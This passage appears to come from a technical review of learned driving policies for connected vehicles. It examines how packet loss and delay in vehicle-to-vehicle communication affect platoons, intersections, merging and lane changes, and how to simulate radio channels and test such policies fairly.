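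Xu and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds, for a million steps per run. The reward penalized errors in gap and speed, jerky driving and, most heavily, gaps below a safe distance. The leader followed a recorded trajectory from NGSIM, a US data set of real traffic, on a congested stretch of I-80 near San Francisco.

Xu and colleagues compared DCT-MARL with four other methods. DWOC is an optimization-based controller that weights each vehicle's information according to link quality. D³PG is a single-agent learning method that adapts its communication links, and they gave it the same delay compensation as DCT-MARL. DEC-MARL compensates for delay but always uses the same links. LEB-MARL learns which vehicles to communicate with but doesn't account for link quality.

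The instability index in the table is the average squared error in gap and relative speed, so lower is better. The growth column is based on the square root of this index and shows how much larger the typical error is for the last follower than for the first. Comfort has a maximum of 1, which means perfectly smooth acceleration.

| Method | Instability, first follower | Instability, last follower | Growth in typical error | Comfort, last follower |
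|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWOC | 0.109 | 0.312 | 69 percent | 0.302 |
| DEC-MARL | 0.114 | 0.279 | 56 percent | 0.505 |
| D³PG | 0.097 | 0.221 | 51 percent | 0.548 |
| LEB-MARL | 0.103 | 0.221 | 46 percent | 0.629 |
| DCT-MARL | 0.086 | 0.103 | 9 percent | 0.775 |

DCT-MARL performed best at every position in the platoon, and its lead was largest at the back. But its errors also grew slightly from the first follower to the last, so even these results don't show string stability in the strict sense. The paper doesn't report the spread across the three training runs, so small differences are hard to judge, but the gap between 0.103 and 0.221 is large.

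### How much loss DCT-MARL faced

None of these figures shows how much packet loss worsened the platoon's performance. The comparison tables include no run on a perfect channel, no run without messages and no sweep of the loss rate. Xu and colleagues write that DEC-MARL degrades under high packet loss, but they don't report how many packets any method lost. They also leave out the headway, the noise level and the signal strength a receiver needs.

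A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose the headway is 1 second, the standstill distance 2 m and each vehicle 5 m long. At the top speed of 30 m/s, neighboring vehicles are then 37 m apart from front to front, and the first and last are 185 m apart. The clear-path formula given earlier, with the stated 23 dBm of power, 3 dB of shadowing and Rayleigh fading, leads to these losses:

| Signal that the receiver needs | Neighboring vehicles | First and last vehicle |
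|---|---|---|
| −95 dBm, as in the European trial | 0.01 percent | 0.4 percent |
| −85 dBm, ten times stronger | 0.1 percent | 4 percent |

In the first case, a follower would miss a message from the vehicle directly ahead about once in 13 minutes. Congested traffic is slower, with shorter gaps, so actual losses would be rarer still. Colliding transmissions would add to the losses, but six vehicles sending once every 100 milliseconds barely use the channel's four subchannels. If they chose their slots at random, each link would lose about 2 percent of its messages to collisions. Other traffic on the channel could raise the loss, but the paper doesn't mention any.

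The platoon may therefore have lost only a few percent of its messages. According to Vegamoor and colleagues' formula, a conventional controller with τ = 0.5 seconds and K_a = 0.4 could compensate for 2 percent loss by adding about 10 cm to the gap at 25 m/s. If the loss was that light, most of DCT-MARL's advantage probably comes from how it handles delay, which senders it uses or how well it learned. The results would then be weak evidence of how it would drive at 30 or 60 percent loss.

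The vehicles as described also have no radar, so a vehicle that misses its predecessor's message apparently has no other measurement of the gap. A real car would have radar, and a plain ACC controller with a suitable headway would be a strong baseline under heavy packet loss because its performance doesn't depend on the channel.

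## Intersections, merging and lane changes under packet loss and delay

In the few published experiments on intersections, merging and lane changes, packet loss and delay mostly had small effects. The vehicles made good use of old messages, but the test channels and traffic were also fairly easy. In principle, lost messages should do more harm at a crossing or on-ramp than in a platoon, because the vehicle that matters most is often on another road, out of the radar's view. In a platoon, that vehicle is directly ahead, so the follower can fall back on radar.

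### A crossing that loses half its messages

Fan and colleagues designed SIGN-MAPPO, their system for the four-way crossing, to work with lost and delayed messages. Each front CAV uses the last valid records it holds to build its own graph of the vehicles nearest the stop line, up to three per incoming lane. The graph links vehicles whose routes cross and links each lane's front vehicle to the one behind it. A graph attention network then proposes Stop or Go.

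The cars then exchange these proposals and apply the conflict rule, which changes a Go to Stop if it conflicts with a higher-priority Go. The rule also stops a car if a human-driven vehicle seems about to cross its path. If every request fails and the queue keeps growing, the rule checks again for a car that can go safely, so the cars don't wait for each other forever.

The main test ran in the traffic simulator SUMO, with three incoming lanes on each approach and 90 vehicles, half of them CAVs. After 300 training episodes, Fan and colleagues compared SIGN-MAPPO with six other methods over 45 test episodes of up to ten minutes each. One of these methods, All-Go, sends every front CAV into the junction.

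| Method | Vehicles that crossed | Vehicles in a collision | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-MAPPO | 97.53% | 0.10% | 35.28 s |
| Mixed-Traffic Controller (learned) | 92.56% | 0.00% | 52.89 s |
| Conflict-TTC (fixed rule) | 100.00% | 0.20% | 97.47 s |
| FCFS-Priority (first come, first served) | 92.30% | 1.17% | 58.18 s |
| MLP-MAPPO (learned) | 74.64% | 3.89% | 31.13 s |
| Attn-MAPPO (learned) | 73.04% | 6.68% | 30.00 s |
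| All-Go | 70.02% | 6.56% | 30.37 s |

The crossing times include only vehicles that got across, which makes the last three methods look better than they are. SIGN-MAPPO's collision rate corresponds to about 4 of 4,050 vehicles, too few to rank it against the two methods with collision rates of 0.00 and 0.20 percent. Attn-MAPPO did no better than All-Go, so it was a weak baseline.

To test packet loss, Fan and colleagues froze the trained policy and deleted 10 to 50 percent of the vehicle-state records, leaving the intention messages intact. This mainly lengthened crossing time, by about one to two times its standard deviation across loss-free episodes, and hardly changed completion and collision rates. Delaying the records by 30 to 180 milliseconds had a similar effect.

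A second test deleted 10 to 50 percent of the intention messages, while the state records had a constant 3 percent loss and a 60-millisecond delay. Crossing times and collisions stayed close to the reference, and completion fluctuated slightly. Delaying the intentions by up to 180 milliseconds changed no measure by more than about a third of a standard deviation.

Fan and colleagues give these changes only in standard deviations, which can hide a large relative increase in a rare event. Suppose the 4 vehicles in the main test collided in two pairs, in different episodes. The collision rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 percentage points between episodes. If the loss-free reference was similar, an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation would more than double the collision rate but be barely visible on charts with a shaded band from −3 to 3. The test is good evidence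 against a collapse, but much weaker evidence that collisions stayed equally rare.

They also don't state how many messages the channel lost during training. The policy may have tolerated packet loss because of its design, or because it had already encountered it in training.

### Why half the messages were enough

With 50 percent independent loss and ten records a second, a new record arrives every 0.2 seconds on average. A car at the target speed of 13.89 m/s covers 2.8 m in that time. Most cars were much slower because they spent most of the crossing time waiting. Even if the junction adds 30 m to the 55 m approach, an average crossing time of 35 seconds means an average speed of 2.4 m/s. A waiting car's recorded position stays correct however old the record is.

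Cars also get many chances to correct a mistake, because a car approaching at full speed makes about 40 decisions between entering the 55 m zone and reaching the stop line, and it sends a new intention with each one. If each message has an independent 50 percent chance of being lost, the chance that a particular receiver misses ten in a row is 0.1 percent. A lost intention matters only when cars with conflicting routes want to go at about the same time.

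The channel was easier to cope with than its loss rate suggests, because Fan and colleagues set the V2V range to more than twice the length of the control region, or over 110 m, and deleted messages independently on each link. The average loss was severe enough, since the formulas for a path blocked by buildings gave 23 to 38 percent at the distances that matter at this crossing. But a building blocks many messages in a row, and Fan and colleagues didn't test such burst losses. At 50 percent loss, the chance of missing ten messages in a row is 0.1 percent if losses are independent, but 19 percent if each lost message has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another.

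Switching off the intention messages altogether reduced completion from 97.53 to 90.77 percent and raised the collision rate from 0.10 to 1.22 percent, or from about 4 vehicles to 49. The average crossing time barely changed. Losing half of these messages did far less harm than losing them all, which makes sense when most messages repeat the previous one. The cars still exchanged their positions and speeds in this test, so it isn't a no-communication baseline.

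None of the competing methods was tested under packet loss. SIGN-MAPPO may be unusually tolerant of it, or this crossing may be easy enough that a simple rule such as Conflict-TTC would have performed just as well.

The loss tests also left out driving where fresh information matters most. In a separate test with heavy traffic, 70 percent of the human drivers were aggressive and some made sudden moves, such as emergency braking or forced lane changes. The collision rate was 8.42 percent, compared with 0.10 percent in heavy traffic without these conditions. Fan and colleagues explain that a sudden move can immediately make the CAVs' predictions out of date. Lost records would probably make this worse, but they didn't test sudden moves and lost records together.

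Predicting human drivers' intentions can partly make up for the messages they don't send. With 65 percent hesitant drivers, removing the predicted intentions raised the collision rate from 0.09 to 0.34 percent and the average crossing time from 43.9 to 49.9 seconds. The predictor correctly identified 89 percent of the cases in which a driver would enter the junction within a second. It could perhaps also predict the intentions of a CAV whose messages have stopped arriving, although Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

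### Merging when messages are lost

A car on an acceleration lane must merge before the lane ends, whereas a car at a stop line can keep waiting. *Novel Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robust Decision Making of CAV under Delays* (Kherroubi, 2024) reports the most extensive test of merging under packet loss. One learning car merges onto a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 near San Francisco. It controls only its acceleration and receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles by radio. The other vehicles follow a model of human driving, so this is single-agent learning.

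Kherroubi tested every combination of five packet loss rates, from 10 to 90 percent, and five average delays, from 10 to 90 milliseconds, with 10,000 merges per combination. One version of the policy trained with regular, complete data, and the other three trained with 70 percent loss and an average delay of 50 milliseconds. One of these three used a standard algorithm, another filled the gaps in the data with a model of the vehicles' motion, and the third used Kherroubi's own algorithm, Blind Actor-critic.

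Blind Actor-critic changes how the critic learns from irregular data. A standard algorithm treats the time between two received records as one step, however long it was. With the discount factor γ = 0.98, it therefore multiplies the value of the next received state by 0.98, even if that state came five steps later and the correct factor is 0.98⁵, or 0.90. It also ignores the rewards in between. For a gap of n steps, Blind Actor-critic instead uses the training target

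r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·V(next received state),

where V is the critic's estimate. It fills in the missing rewards r by drawing a straight line between the two known ones.

| Training | Collisions | Emergency braking | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 15 | 23 | 109 km/h |
| 70 percent loss, standard algorithm | 7 | 7 | 109 km/h |
| 70 percent loss, motion model | 15 | 27 | 113 km/h |
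| 70 percent loss, Blind Actor-critic | 0 | 0 | 114 km/h |

Loss mattered more than delay, and the first three policies performed worst at loss rates of 50 percent and above. This is plausible, because at 90 percent loss only one record in ten arrives. If the car sampled the traffic every tenth of a second, the average wait between records would be one second, far longer than the longest average delay of 90 milliseconds.

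Kherroubi doesn't make clear whether the counts cover all 25 combinations. If they do, even the policy trained on complete data had only 15 collisions in 250,000 merges. The traffic was light, with one vehicle every 3.25 seconds, or about every 70 to 110 m at 22 to 34 m/s. Ibork and colleagues simulated a highway with more than three times as many vehicles per lane, and 2.66 percent of their automated vehicles collided even without deliberate degradation of the channel. Kherroubi's result therefore shows that a car can find a large gap with very few messages, but it is little evidence that a car could squeeze into a small one.

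The standard algorithm was also at an avoidable disadvantage because the simulated channel withheld the rewards along with the records. Only training uses rewards, and a simulator can calculate them at every step. Kherroubi didn't test whether a standard algorithm with the true rewards would do as well as Blind Actor-critic.

### Merging with old or wrong data

Packet loss and delay both leave a car with old data, so experiments with long delays give some idea of how a policy would cope with an outage. In *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency*, Tabrizian, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a single car to merge using data from a roadside unit that arrived up to two seconds late. The car had access to its own position and speed but had no sensors for other vehicles.

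The DAROM system gives the policy the latest record, its age and the car's own actions since then. An encoder, a neural network with memory, combines these inputs. A safety controller then checks the chosen action. The table shows results in the heaviest traffic, from 500 test episodes for each of three random seeds.

| Version | Merged | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Full DAROM | 99.80% | 0.00% |
| Without the safety controller | 97.60% | 2.40% |
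| Without the encoder | 97.41% | 0.13% |
| Positions extrapolated at constant speed | 94.94% | 4.79% |
| Old record only | 41.25% | 56.75% |
| Old record and its age | 0.00% | 100.00% |

Tabrizian and colleagues write that the version without the encoder collided in 2.46 percent of episodes, but their results table gives 2.46 percent as the share of episodes in which the car never merged. The encoder therefore mostly helped the car complete the merge and had little effect on collisions.

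Knowing a record's age can't make the best possible policy worse, because the policy could ignore it. So in the last two rows, the version with 100 percent collisions must have failed to learn. These rows show how well each version trained, and can't be used to work out how much knowing the age helps.

The delays may also have been milder than "up to two seconds" suggests. In Tabrizian and colleagues' worked example, the car generally uses the newest record that has arrived, which may have arrived before older ones. If the simulation works this way and draws each delay evenly between 0 and 2 seconds, the record the car uses is 0.44 seconds old on average and more than one second old about 2 percent of the time.

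A further test, more relevant to outages, used congested periods that lasted one second on average, during which new records took one to two seconds to arrive. DAROM had never trained on such periods but merged successfully every time. However, every record eventually arrived, and Tabrizian and colleagues leave packet loss to future work.

When several cars are learning together, the effects of incorrect data can be harder to contain. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained four CAVs to merge while a second learning program falsified some of their data about one another. In one example, a car received a position that made a neighbor seem too far away, and it crashed into that neighbor two steps later. In another, the neighbor seemed too close, so the car braked unnecessarily and two others then braked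 as well. Outdated data can also make a neighbor seem too far away or too close.

Shi and colleagues' method, OFT-MARL, gives each car a network with memory that compares new data with the recent past. It detected 95.8 percent of the false records and reduced the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 m. With false data in both training and testing, OFT-MARL had a collision rate of 12.5 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for standard MADDPG. Even without false data, MADDPG had a collision rate of 11.3 percent, because the researchers deliberately made the task difficult, with small gaps and cars that accelerate differently.

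These results don't measure tolerance to packet loss. Lost data is easier to handle than false data in one respect, since the receiver can tell that a message is missing without detecting an error. But the receiver then gets no new information about the neighbor that sent it, whereas the false records were always close to the true values.

### Lane changes, from simulation to model cars

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) applied learned driving outside simulation. They trained their system, RSR-RSMARL, in the driving simulator CARLA with delayed data from neighboring cars. The system chooses between keeping its lane, changing lanes, accelerating, braking and making an emergency stop. A safety filter checks each action before a controller carries it out. The controller is either PID, which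 reacts to the current error, or MPC, which plans several steps ahead.

The simulation results come from 50 test episodes per row. Return is the total discounted reward, so higher is better.

| Version | Delay | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSR-RSMARL, MPC | 1 step | 0 | 120.23 |
| RSR-RSMARL, MPC | 2 steps | 2 | 125.18 |
| RSR-RSMARL, MPC | 5 steps | 1 | 161.90 |
| RSR-RSMARL, MPC | Varies from 0 to 5 steps | 0 | 139.71 |
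| RSR-RSMARL, PID | 2 steps | 2 | 129.52 |
| RSR-RSMARL, PID | Varies from 0 to 5 steps | 0 | 124.18 |
| Random noise in training | 2 steps | 10 | 95.07 |
| Safety filter, no delay in training | 2 steps | 15 | 75.65 |
| Delay in training, no safety filter | 2 steps | 42 | 28.84 |
| Neither robust training nor safety filter | 2 steps | 45 | 25.26 |

At a delay of two steps, the full system had 2 collisions, the version trained without delay had 15, and the version without the filter had 42. The filter seems to have prevented more collisions than training with delay did, but the version trained without delay is Safe-RMM, the earlier method by Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, which may differ from the full system in other ways.

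The longest fixed delay gave the highest return, which is puzzling. A car with fresh data could store it for five steps before using it, so the best policy can't gain from older data. Smith and colleagues explain that a policy trained for one known delay can specialize in it, but so could the policies trained for delays of one and two steps. Some training runs may have gone better than others, or the policy with the oldest data may have learned to pay less attention to other cars and drive faster. Either way, a difference of 40 points in return doesn't reliably show the effect of delay here.

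Smith and colleagues then ran the trained policies on one-tenth-scale cars, without further training, on a three-lane track and a two-lane oval. The next table gives results with zero, one and two obstacles, in that order. The collision counts were the same on both tracks.

| Version | Collisions | Time, three-lane track (s) | Time, oval (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying delay in training, MPC | 0 / 0 / 0 | 33.1 / 34.0 / 34.5 | 47.5 / 48.6 / 50.2 |
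| Fixed delay in training, MPC | 0 / 0 / 0 | 33.6 / 34.8 / 35.2 | 48.2 / 49.7 / 51.4 |
| Varying delay in training, PID | 0 / 0 / 0 | 34.2 / 35.4 / 36.1 | 48.1 / 49.4 / 51.6 |
| Fixed delay in training, PID | 0 / 0 / 0 | 34.8 / 36.0 / 36.8 | 48.9 / 50.3 / 52.4 |
| No messages, PID | 0 / 1 / 1 | 36.7 / 37.9 / 39.5 | 54.8 / 56.2 / 57.1 |
| No delay in training, MPC | 0 / 1 / 2 | 34.5 / 35.3 / 36.1 | 50.2 / 51.5 / 53.0 |
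| No safety filter, PID | 1 / 2 / 3 | 36.8 / 37.5 / 38.0 | 51.3 / 52.5 / 53.1 |
| Random noise in training | 2 / 3 / 5 | 36.5 / 37.8 / 39.2 | 52.0 / 57.6 / 59.0 |

The fairest way to measure what communication adds is to compare the PID version trained with varying delay to the PID version without messages. The cars with messages finished 7 to 12 percent sooner and had no collisions, while those without messages had 4. The version that used messages but had not trained with delay was also faster than the one without messages, but it was no safer, with 6 collisions.

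The collision counts should be read with caution. Smith and colleagues don't state how many runs each count is based on, and each of the eight versions has the same count on both tracks, which would be surprising if the trials were independent.

The real channel also added little delay. The cars sent messages over Wi-Fi five times a second, with a latency of 10 to 20 milliseconds. Without losses, the newest record was about 115 milliseconds old on average, mostly because of the wait for the next message. A single lost message would add 200 milliseconds, at least ten times the measured latency, but Smith and colleagues didn't test packet loss. Dong and colleagues varied the communication range in their lane-changing task, but with only one learning car. There is therefore little basis for predicting how lost messages would affect learned lane changes between several CAVs.

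### Safety filters and conflict rules

The safety filter in RSR-RSMARL and the conflict rule in SIGN-MAPPO both check an action after the policy has chosen it. A filter usually uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the limit. The filter makes the smallest change to the planned action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −κ·h,

where κ is a positive constant. The closer the car is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it.

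In a simplified example, h is the gap to another car minus a minimum of 10 m, and κ is 0.5 per second. The gap may then shrink at up to 10 m/s when it is 30 m, but only at up to 2 m/s when it is 14 m.

These checks prevented many collisions in the experiments. The safety controller of Tabrizian and colleagues overrides an action if the gap is shorter than the required stopping distance plus a minimum distance. It cut the collision rate from 8.18 to 0.40 percent in light traffic, from 14.84 percent to zero in medium traffic and from 2.40 percent to zero in heavy traffic. Without the controller, the policy collided most often in medium traffic, which suggests that uneven training caused some of the collisions.

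A policy could learn to propose unsafe actions and rely on the safety check to correct them. Smith and colleagues discourage this by subtracting reward whenever the filter intervenes, and Fan and colleagues do the same when the conflict rule changes a Go to Stop. The conflict rule changed about 40 percent of proposals early in training and between 20 and 25 percent later. In RSR-RSMARL, the filter intervened in 18.7 percent of cases without V2V messages and 11.4 percent with them.

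But the filter of Smith and colleagues takes the positions of neighboring cars from the same messages as the policy, so lost or delayed messages affect it too. Suppose that two cars are closing at 10 m/s and the last record, half a second old, shows a gap of 30 m. The true gap is 25 m, where the limit is 7.5 m/s, but the filter still allows 10 m/s. Smith and colleagues add a margin for this kind of error, and here 5 m would be enough if both cars kept their speed. After a two-second outage in which the other car might have been braking at 6 m/s², the margin would have to be 32 m, more than the whole recorded gap. The filter would then find no safe action and order an emergency stop.

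Tabrizian and colleagues refer to the "current gap" when describing DAROM's safety controller, but don't explain how a car without sensors for other vehicles would know this gap. If the controller read the true gap from the simulator, the result of zero collisions in medium and heavy traffic would be too optimistic.

*Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles to Enhance Safety* (2025) also combines merging with a barrier-function filter and relies on Basic Safety Messages. The paper lists as an advantage of V2V that no information is lost when the line of sight is blocked. Radio signals can often get around an obstacle that blocks a camera, but buildings and hills greatly reduced reception in Boban's road tests.

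Rodrigues da Silva and Lin (2016), in *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications*, proved that a class of car-following controllers avoids every collision that would be the controlled vehicle's fault, even with random delays and lost packets. The proof requires a known upper limit on the delay, which a lossy channel does not have. At ten messages a second and 50 percent independent loss, the last six messages (0.6 seconds) have all been lost 1.6 percent of the time, and a guarantee that assumed at least one of the six arrived would not apply then.

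Developers can give each record an expiry age and treat the sender as a possible danger after that. SIGN-MAPPO's conflict rule instead lets both cars go if the lower-priority car has never received the higher-priority car's Go message. At a crossing, stopping until a message arrives would be safer and would only delay the car. On an on-ramp, waiting for a message could leave a car stopped at the end of the acceleration lane, where it would have to join fast traffic from a standstill.

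## How to simulate the channel and test a learned policy fairly

A fair test needs a simulated channel that produces the relevant failures, and enough episodes to detect the rare ones. If message losses are infrequent and independent, the policy is almost never tested on a two-second outage, and it is never tested at a blind corner if the simulation has no buildings.

### Seven ways to model the channel

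The table runs roughly from the cheapest and least realistic model to the most expensive and most realistic.

| Channel model | What decides whether a message arrives | Failures it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss | One random draw per message | Bad reactions to a single missing message | Distance, long outages |
| Burst loss | A random draw and the link's current state | Relying on old records for too long | Which cars lose contact, and where |
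| PRR table by distance and traffic density | A random draw against the table's value | Missing messages from distant cars or in dense traffic | Bursts and blind corners, unless someone adds them |
| Path loss with fading | Signal strength at the receiver | Lost contact behind buildings and trucks, if the model contains them | Competing transmissions |
| Coupled network simulator | Signal, noise and interference for every packet | Congestion that the cars cause themselves, repeated slot collisions | Hardware faults |
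| Radio emulation | Real radios, linked by imitated signal paths | Retransmission delays, software faults | Large numbers of vehicles |
| Real radios on the road | The actual surroundings | Effects of antennas, cables and real obstacles | Exact repetition, dangerous situations |

The order is only rough, because a detailed model can still get outages wrong. Carpenter, in *Advancing Connected Vehicle Technologies by Improving Vehicular Channel Model Accuracy*, compared five models using about 2,000 encounters from a trial of nearly 3,000 radio-equipped vehicles around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The fixed-radius model did worst, with a best-fitting radius of only 10.6 m and a PRR error three to seven times that of the other models.

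The other four models combined path loss with random fading, and one also included buildings. They matched average reception much better, but because they drew the outcome of each message independently, they predicted too many gaps of 0.2 to 20 seconds and too few long runs of successful reception.

Carpenter then added a burst generator to one of these models and checked how often a car received at least one message within 0.3 seconds. In the recordings, a car did so nearly 80 percent of the time at 10 m, 30 percent at 100 m and 10 percent at 200 m. The independent model predicted 100 percent at 10 m and zero beyond 140 m. Adding bursts cut the error by a factor of 31. Carpenter derived the generator from the same Ann Arbor data, so it may fit another city less well. Even so, a simple burst model may test outages better than a detailed fading model without bursts.

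Maps show only some of the obstacles that block signals between vehicles. Mapped objects blocked about 60 percent of the paths between vehicles in Ann Arbor, but the free map OpenStreetMap lacked many buildings, and no map shows the positions of trucks, which can also block signals.

### Connecting traffic, radio and policy

A coupled simulation runs a traffic simulator and a network simulator side by side. In *Veins*, by Sommer, Eckhoff and colleagues, the traffic simulator SUMO moves the vehicles and reports their positions, typically every 100 milliseconds. The network simulator OMNeT++ moves a matching set of radios and calculates which messages arrive.

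For each receiver, Veins adds the antenna gains to the transmit power and subtracts the losses along the path. Sommer, Eckhoff and colleagues (2011), in *A Computationally Inexpensive Empirical Model of IEEE 802.11p Radio Shadowing*, used measurements with real radios to estimate the effect of buildings. Veins represents this effect as a loss for every wall plus a loss for every meter inside the building. It then calculates

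SINR = P / (N + I),

where P is the power of the wanted packet, N the noise and I the combined power of all other transmissions. From this ratio it derives the probability of errors, and random draws decide whether the receiver can decode the packet.

Suppose a packet arrives at −80 dBm, the noise is −99 dBm, and decoding requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 10 dB. On a quiet channel the ratio is 19 dB, so the receiver decodes the packet. If another car's signal arrives at −85 dBm at the same time, the ratio of signal to interference plus noise is only about 5 dB, and the receiver loses the packet. A model with only path loss and fading can't produce this failure.

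The policy then chooses an action based on the messages that arrived. Veins can pass commands such as emergency braking back to SUMO, which moves the vehicles again.

*OpenCAMS* (Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues, 2025) added the driving simulator CARLA, which supplies cameras, lidar and realistic vehicle physics. SUMO advances only after both OMNeT++ and CARLA have finished the current step. This prevents vehicles from acting on messages from later time steps, but it limits the simulation to the speed of the slowest program, often OMNeT++.

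*ColosSUMO* (Gemmi, Johari and colleagues, 2024) connected SUMO to Colosseum, a test bed in Boston with 128 real software-controlled radios. Hardware imitates the signal path between each pair of radios and updates it up to 1,000 times a second. In a demonstration, three cars kept a gap of about 5 m while exchanging messages through a 5G base station. When the signal weakened, retransmissions pushed the delay above 300 milliseconds. The cars then switched to radar-based ACC, and the gap grew to 12 m.

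Complete silence would never trigger their fallback, which they present only as a proof of concept, because a car checks the delay only when a message arrives. This test didn't expose that weakness, but a test with a total outage would.

Even in a coupled simulation, a program can copy positions straight from SUMO into the policy's inputs, leaving the network simulator with no effect. A simple check is to block every message. If the policy drives exactly as before, either it ignores messages or its inputs bypass the network simulator.

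### Interfaces for reinforcement learning

Learning programs often control a simulator through a "gym", a standard interface that OpenAI introduced. One command restarts the simulation and returns the first observations. Another carries out an action, advances the simulation and returns the new observations, the reward and whether the episode has ended.

Gawłowicz and Zubow (2018), in *ns3-gym*, built such an interface for the network simulator ns-3. ns3-gym doesn't simulate vehicle movement, so Schettler, Buse and colleagues, in *How to Train your ITS?*, built an interface for Veins. The released software, TU Berlin's *Veins-Gym*, works with machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch.

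In the example by Schettler and colleagues, a single agent chooses between radio and headlight signals for messages between two cars on a mountain road. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for C-V2X RAT Selection* (Schaffenroth, Kölbel and colleagues, 2026) uses ns-3 and SUMO to train many vehicles at once with MAPPO. Each vehicle chooses whether to send a message directly, through the phone network, or both. Neither study trains cars to drive, but the same connections could carry driving commands.

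### Why full network simulation is expensive

Nakka and colleagues trained their merging policy for up to 7.5 million steps. Schaffenroth and colleagues needed about 17.6 hours for 480,000 steps, or 0.13 seconds per step. At that speed, 7.5 million steps would take 11 days, and ten repetitions with different random seeds would take almost four months on the same computer.

Large scenes are slower still, because every broadcast has many possible receivers and may interfere with other messages. In *Comparative Study of Simulators for Vehicular Networks*, Saghir, Karunathilake and Förster (2024) simulated 400 seconds of traffic with up to about 600 vehicles, which took about 13 hours in OMNeT++ and 17.5 hours in ns-3. At the OMNeT++ speed, a million steps of 0.1 seconds would take about 135 days. Simplifying the traffic model would hardly help, because according to Sommer and colleagues, simulating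 traffic takes only fractions of a percent of the running time in a reasonably complex network simulation.

Radio emulation uses real radios, which run in real time, so a million steps take at least 28 hours no matter how fast the computer is.

### Replacing the network simulator with a table

Developers can instead run the network simulator in advance, record how often messages arrive under different conditions, and use the results during training. Killat and Hartenstein (2009), in *An Empirical Model for Probability of Packet Reception*, did this with a formula for 802.11p radios on a straight highway. Without competing transmissions, the probability of reception at distance x is

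PRR = e^(−3(x/ψ)²) · (1 + 3(x/ψ)² + 4.5(x/ψ)⁴),

where ψ expresses transmit power as a nominal range. The formula gives 96 percent at half the nominal range and 42 percent at the full range.

To include other traffic, Killat and Hartenstein replaced the numbers in the second bracket with terms that depend on ψ and on the channel load

ξ = vehicles per kilometer × ψ in kilometers × messages per second.

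They fitted these terms to about 190 simulated scenarios, each with 30 random seeds. The largest error in each scenario averaged 0.8 percent across scenarios and was 2.7 percent at worst. An earlier study they cite used a similar method to make a sample simulation 500 times faster. The same speed-up would cut 13 hours to about a minute and a half.

The formula applies only up to a load of 500. With a nominal range of 300 m and ten messages a second, 150 vehicles per kilometer give a load of 450, but 200 give 600, which is over the limit. The formula also doesn't account for buildings or describe how losses are correlated over time.

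For each combination of distance, traffic density and clear or blocked view, a table for driving could store the packet reception ratio (PRR) and the chance that a message is lost if the previous one was lost. During training, the program would look up both numbers and use them in a two-state burst model. If the policy can change how often cars transmit, the table also needs message rate as an input to account for the congestion they cause.

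The full simulator is still useful for the final test, which needs much less simulated driving than training does. At the speed of Schaffenroth and colleagues' simulation, 300 one-minute test episodes would take less than seven hours.

### Calibrating the channel against measurements

A table built from a simulator will contain any errors in that simulator. *Improving VANET Simulation Channel Model in an Urban Environment via Calibration* (Gammaa, Tran and colleagues, 2025) compared Veins with measurements from downtown Chattanooga, Tennessee, where a car exchanged DSRC messages with a roadside unit. With the default settings of its built-in example, Veins behaved like a perfect channel at any distance. A researcher who kept those settings could therefore truthfully report using a network simulator even though the policy was trained with perfect communication.

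They measured the error as the root-mean-square difference between simulated and real packet delivery across distance ranges.

| Simulated channel | Error |
|---|---|
| Default settings | Above 6.4 |
| More background noise | 2.3 |
| New fading model, calibrated | 0.908 |

The paper gives no unit for the error, so only the relative changes are meaningful. Calibration reduced the error by about 86 percent, and raising the noise level alone accounted for about three quarters of that reduction. The last step used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best settings, and took more than 5,500 simulation runs.

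Good agreement doesn't prove that the settings are physically right. The calibrated signal weakens with distance to the power 1.51, more slowly than in empty space, where the power is 2. Other settings may compensate for this, and the combination could fail on another street. Gammaa and colleagues didn't model buildings or other vehicles as obstacles, although their measurements suggest that something blocked the signal in places. They report no test on a separate drive or on links between cars.

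Researchers need to calibrate whichever simulator they choose. In the 100-second runs by Saghir and colleagues, 41 percent of packets arrived in OMNeT++ but only 4.2 percent in ns-3. One possible reason is that ns-3 created all the vehicles at the start, so their radios were active before they began to drive. Before training, researchers should plot the PRR against distance, plot the lengths of the gaps, and compare both plots with road measurements.

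### A fair comparison

The most informative test is to train a policy on each channel and evaluate it on all of them. With four channels (perfect, 30 percent independent loss, 30 percent burst loss, and a calibrated channel with buildings), this gives 16 results. Comparing the policies on one test channel shows how much performance drops when a policy was trained on a different channel. Comparing independent with burst loss at the same average rate shows the effect of longer outages. At least one further test channel should be unlike all the training channels, because real road conditions will also differ from them. All tests should use frozen policies, as Fan and colleagues did at their crossing.

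The no-communication baseline needs its own training and should be tested on every channel. Because it doesn't use the channel, any change in its score beyond chance points to an error in the experiment.

Comparing a learned policy with a hand-written controller shows whether learning was worthwhile. Schaffenroth and colleagues included several simple rules in their comparison, and one of them, always using the same radio link, beat both learned methods in all eight settings where vehicles sent only CAMs. For driving, suitable baselines include ACC in a platoon and a rule based on arrival times at a crossing.

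Rivals should face the same lost messages and use the same method to fill the gaps, unlike in the StarCraft test of TMC.

Researchers also shouldn't use the final comparison to choose which trained network represents a method. Schettler and colleagues trained 36 networks and compared the best one with the hand-written rules. If 36 networks were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the average. Choosing the network on one set of episodes and testing it on another avoids this bias.

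Tests should pair random seeds across methods, so that every method faces the same traffic and the same random draws for message loss. The program should fix a random number in advance for each sender, receiver and time step, and deliver a message if its number is below the current PRR. Starting the random number generator from the same seed isn't enough, because the sequences drift apart as soon as one policy sends an extra message. For burst loss, the program should also fix the random numbers that determine when the channel switches between good and bad states.

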